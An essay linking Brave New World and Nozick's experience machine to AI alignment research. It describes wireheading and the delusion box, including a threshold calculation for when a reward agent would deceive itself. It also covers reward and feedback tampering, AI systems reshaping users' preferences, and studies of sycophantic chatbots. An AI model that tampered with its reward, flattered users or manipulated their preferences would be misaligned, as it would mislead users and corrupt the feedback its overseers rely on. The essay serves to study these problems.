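In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2019) tested the claim that expert training protects philosophers from the biases of lay people, and found that philosophers do make this kind of mistake. Among the philosophers who chose reality, 46% had ignored a condition of the story or added one of their own, compared with 39% of the lay people. One wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." The philosophers were only slightly more consistent than lay people from one version of the story to the next. Textbooks have also taught generations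 of students that one should refuse the machine, so the 77% did not all reach their answers independently.

### Whether people would call it happiness

Some readers deny that the World State's citizens are happy. Psychologists usually define happiness as frequent good feelings, few bad ones and high satisfaction with life. By that definition, Lenina is happy on most days. To test whether ordinary people use the word this way, De Freitas, Gruber and Knobe described someone who meets the whole definition but leads a morally bad life. *True Happiness* (Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, 2017), a larger project of five studies, found that moral judgments about a person's life influence how happy people say the person is. Academic researchers' answers showed the same effect.

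If ordinary people do use the word in this way, a reader who says Huxley's citizens aren't "really" happy is speaking normal English. But later experiments point to a different explanation. People seem to assume that very wicked people must also be disturbed, so they doubt that such people feel as good as the story claims. When researchers described people who wronged outsiders with their own society's approval, a large majority thought the wrongdoers' bad character made their lives less good, but not that it reduced their happiness or well-being. Studies of bad people bear only indirectly on Lenina, who isn't wicked but whose life lacks depth.

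In *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisited*, Joshua Knobe describes an early experiment in which the philosopher Dan Haybron told people about a man who thinks everything in his life is going well when it is all going catastrophically badly. They judged that the man was happy but did not have well-being, which roughly agrees with Nozick's view.

More recent results are less favourable to him. In *Happiness and well-being*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) varied people's inner states and outer circumstances over several studies. Inner states had far more influence than circumstances on whether participants said someone was "happy", was "doing well" or even had a "good life". Lenina's inner state is mostly cheerful, and unlike Haybron's deluded man she is right about her circumstances. These results suggest that ordinary people would rate her life higher than the argument from soma requires.

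### Bias, habit and conditioning

Even if a large majority preferred reality, that would not settle whether reality, or anything else besides pleasure, is good for people. Most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't isn't necessarily making a mistake. Nozick's defenders can argue more modestly that if nearly everyone values reality, the best explanation is that reality is valuable. The experiments weaken that argument by suggesting that habit could also explain the preference. Crisp, as Bramble summarises him, suggests an evolutionary explanation. Early humans who cared about honesty and real achievement were harder to deceive and more useful on a hunt, so they left more descendants, regardless of what was good for them.

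None of this shows that pleasure is the only thing that matters. A biased judgment can still be correct, and not everyone's judgment fits the proposed explanations. Bramble finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best for a person, although he doubts he wants contact with reality for its own sake.

Smith objects to the whole method because people filling in a form cannot put themselves in the position of someone who really faces the choice. The encyclopedia article replies that detachment makes for better judgment. That reply is fair if the question is what would be good for Boris, but it doesn't help assess Kass's prediction about what people will do when the pill is on sale.

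The people in these studies were mostly students, online workers and English-speaking philosophers, and none had been conditioned like the citizens of the World State. A Beta would presumably say yes to soma, but her answer would show only that the sleep-teaching had worked. Weijers's remedy for bias, asking people to choose for a stranger, would not help, because sleep-teaching also shaped her beliefs about what is good for everyone else.

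## Soma, wireheading and AI systems that shape what people want

A Beta in *Brave New World* who praises soma has been conditioned to do so, which makes her praise weak evidence that the drug is good for her. AI alignment researchers face the same difficulty when they train a system on human approval, because the system may find ways of producing that approval. Their technical papers rarely mention soma, and the novel appears mostly in essays.

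Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who helped to found the field of AI alignment, opened a 2009 essay on what would make a future worth having with George Orwell's remark that *Brave New World* expresses modern people's fear of a "rationalised hedonistic society" they have the power to create. Yudkowsky agreed with Orwell that attractive utopias are very hard to describe. He also argued that challenge, novelty and individuality matter to human brains and not to minds in general, so a machine would have no reason to preserve them unless its builders gave it one.

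Yudkowsky had already argued against aiming only at happiness, without drawing on Huxley, in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky thought this possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take the pills. For him, a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody enjoys it, which is close to the hybrid theory of well-being. He also cares whether people reached their situation by their own efforts, and would think less of a future that a hidden "puppet master" had arranged, even if nobody noticed. This last objection applies better to conditioning than to soma, which people take knowingly.

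The essay describes Yudkowsky's own values, and about half the people in Hindriks and Douven's survey said they would take a pill for lifelong pleasure. But a machine whose only goal was to maximise pleasure would have to give Yudkowsky the pill whether he wanted it or not. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives more extreme examples, in a passage summarised by the think tank IEET. An AI told to make people smile could paralyse their faces. If its programmers forbade it to touch the facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. An AI told to make people happy could put electrodes in their pleasure centres and leave them on.

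A preference-satisfaction target looks safer, since most people don't want electrodes in their heads. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes one in *Human Compatible* (2019). His machine would aim only to realise human preferences, and it would start out uncertain about them and learn from behaviour. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a summary of part of the book, explains that Russell distinguishes a preference from happiness and defines it as whatever a person would choose from a set of options. His machine would leave Yudkowsky alone for as long as he refused the pill. But Russell warned that a machine rewarded for satisfying people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy, like the state that raises its score by removing a woman's unmet wants.

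### Wireheading and the delusion box

Bostrom's electrodes go back to a chance observation in the 1950s. The psychologist James Olds was sending quarter-second trains of current into the brain of a rat in an open field. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had last received the current. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that the current acted as a reward. According to a textbook caption, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, some rats that could switch on the current by pressing a lever did so for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour.

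Wireheading means producing the signal of reward directly instead of achieving what the signal is meant to track. A machine could do this too. In reinforcement learning, engineers give a system a numerical reward, and it learns to act in whatever way brings the most. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) asks what an ideally intelligent agent would do if it had a "delusion box", a device that let it rewrite its own observations before they reached it. For an agent trained by reward, the box is a precise analogy to the rat's lever, according to *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013).

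Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1. Let *P* be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence, and *r* the average reward it expects if it ignores the box. Programming the box to report 1 forever is worth at least *P*. Ignoring it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. Programming the box is therefore the better option once *P* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). An agent that expects 0.5 from ignoring the box will switch to it by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists, and an agent that expects 0.9 will switch by the time it is 91% sure. A higher expected reward delays the switch, but only an expected reward of 1 prevents it.

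Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. An agent with a goal would show itself the observations that count as success, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions would feed itself something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid using the box constantly, because it can't learn much from a box it has programmed. Hibbard's earlier *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that these arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs.

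Ring and Orseau compare the delusion box with human drug use. The reward-driven agent can still reason and take in information about the world, but the agents that seek goals or predictions have to blind themselves to it. Ring and Orseau think this blinding is closer to what human users do. Depending on the dose, soma can leave people aware of the world or cut them off from it.

A wireheaded machine might still be dangerous. When Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code, they found that a reward-driven agent with a delusion box could behave exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. Its reward is already at the maximum, so it only has to protect whatever keeps it there.

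In all these cases the machine gives itself false information, but it can also raise its reward by changing the people who judge it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses "wireheading" only for tampering with the program that computes the reward, or with its output. It calls influencing how that program learns or updates "feedback tampering". If the program learns from people, the machine can do this by flattering them or reshaping their tastes.

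A citizen who takes soma is wireheading in a mild way. But the novel's counterpart to an AI system is the World State, which sees its citizens accurately and makes them more satisfied by altering them. Hibbard proposes scoring an agent by its model of the outside world instead of its raw observations, so that it would gain nothing by fooling its own senses. That would not stop a machine from acting like the World State, because the people it altered really would be satisfied, and an accurate model would include their satisfaction.

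### Whose preferences count

The fullest formal treatment of preference influence, in which an AI system changes what people want, is *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored. Carroll and colleagues observe that existing methods treat a person's preferences as one fixed reward function, and they replace it with a family of functions. At each step the person is in a "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function for scoring the AI's actions. Those actions can move the person from one state to another. When no course of action is best according to every state the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which state's scores count.

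The paper's main example is Bob, to whom an AI can show conspiracy theories. Bob now would never want to see them, even if he later came to believe them, but if he became a conspiracy theorist, he would always want to.

One option is to count Bob's preferences at the time of each action. He scores the first dose of conspiracy theories at −100. It converts him, and he scores every later dose at +100. After three doses the total is +100, so any AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Recommender systems trained over long periods to maximise clicks come close to this rule, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first after switching to the second. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the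 change than it could ever be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

The nursery in *Brave New World* works the same way. Children suffer briefly, then spend their lives wanting things that the state can easily provide.

If only the preferences Bob had at the beginning count, converting him no longer improves the score. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep him that way, and will pull him back if he starts to have doubts. Following the rule can even turn people against the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant motivates him to become one, he hates it, and the assistant keeps him at it because his earlier self would have approved.

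The remaining option is to use the preferences Bob ends up with, which have the appeal of hindsight. This rule ignores his first objection, and converting him raises the system's reward in a single step. In a gentler case, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly, feeling fine about it and approving of what the assistant did. Chatbot developers commonly train their models on people's comparisons of finished answers. Carroll and colleagues liken this to using final preferences, and say it may reward a model for winning over its judges by flattery or by hiding information.

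They examine five further rules, and each has a cost:

- Scoring by the preferences people would have developed without the AI gives up on any improvement that the AI could bring, and can still lead to bad influence.
- Forbidding all influence often leaves the AI with nothing it may do.
- Making the AI care only about the next step doesn't stop clickbait, which pays immediately.
- Choosing one set of preferences as the correct one requires knowing which it is.
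- Allowing only what every reachable version of the person would find at least as good as having no AI rules out almost everything when those versions disagree, as the two Bobs do.

These toy examples, with invented numbers, show that each rule can go wrong, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count. They also admit that the influence in Bob's case can look desirable if the story changes and the numbers stay the same. A man who dreads therapy and is later glad of it could have exactly Bob's scores, so we can't distinguish treatment from indoctrination by the scores alone. Comparing Bob's life with what it would have been without the AI helps somewhat, but only because, like Parfit's addict, he started with tastes of his own.

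### Norms and limits in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should not be aligned to preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, that a single scale can't always represent those values, and that standard decision theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. An AI system should instead follow norms suited to its social role, as a good doctor or teacher does, and everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms. An assistant like Alice's would then have to do what a good assistant does for someone who has asked for help resisting temptation, and her contentment at the end would not justify its actions.

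But a society can corrupt people's roles as well as their wants. Linda's doctor gives her as much soma as she likes, and by the standards of the World State he is doing his job well. If its citizens negotiated norms for a machine, they would probably ask for one that behaved as he does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that they have in mind many systems with different norms, and people who disagree with one another. Most present societies are like that, but then the disagreement is what protects people, and the proposal depends on that disagreement surviving the machines' influence.

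In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will change what people want, and they try to set limits on how. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The AI may pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only within certain constraints. One, "inner coherence", limits how much conflict between the layers may build up over time. Another, "reflective endorsement", limits how much the person, looking back at the end, would wish things had gone differently.

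The World State would pass both tests. A Beta's wants, goals, identity and values all agree because the same voices taught her all of them, and at the end of her life she would endorse the way she had lived. Reflective endorsement also relies on final preferences, the same rule that left Alice's assistant unconstrained. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and safeguards for true belief, which would have to provide nearly all the protection in a case like hers. Applying them requires a way to tell manipulation from teaching that doesn't depend on what the person comes to think.

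A larger group, with members at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants AI to support human flourishing directly. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) define flourishing to include relationships, autonomy and accomplishment as well as pleasure and satisfied desire, so the World State would do badly by this standard. They warn that such a project can become paternalistic if developers build in hidden values and steer users towards them. To guard against this, they would let users and communities choose the goals. This answers Mond well but, like Bostrom's defence of free choice, answers Kass less well.

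### What chatbots do to their users

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that users might prefer flattery to truth, and two recent studies support this. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared eleven leading AI models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

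The participants' approval therefore rose with the damage, and a company that trained its next model on their ratings would get more flattery. But the experiments measured what people said they would do after brief exchanges, so "dependence" in the title means a stated willingness to return, not an observed habit.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used automated methods to find those that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people talked about relationships and lifestyle. In some, the chatbot confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that the user apparently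 sent unchanged.

Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to weaken their judgment. The pattern changed when they seemed to have acted on the advice. For example, users who had sent a message that the chatbot wrote for them tended to rate the conversation poorly, and some expressed regret. People who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly. Ratings of that kind would not penalize Alice's assistant. The study covers one company's product, and potential harm is not the same as actual harm, but it suggests that later feedback can correct a system only when users find out that something has gone wrong.

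For both studies, sleep-teaching is a closer parallel in the novel than soma, because a flattering chatbot changes what a person believes about a quarrel, whereas soma leaves Lenina's desire for John intact.

The likeness to the World State is also limited because several competing companies run the chatbots, rather than a single controller, and the companies' critics publish freely. Competition may not reduce flattery much, since every company gains from a product that users enjoy and return to, but users can still put the same question to a rival's model or to a friend.

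The effects are also partial. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which Facebook altered the posts that 689,003 people saw and shifted the emotions they expressed by a tiny amount. Nothing in these studies comes close to conditioning in infancy, although AI companions do reach people early. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites an estimate by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, that 52% of US teenagers interact with such companions.

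Users can also leave, which almost nobody in the World State can do unless a Controller orders it. Leaving can undo some of the influence, whereas the proof about long-term planning assumes that the influence is irreversible. In another study that Kanwal and Tran cite, researchers paid a randomly chosen group of people to deactivate Facebook before the 2018 US election. These people had already been free to leave, but did so only when paid. After leaving, they followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being.
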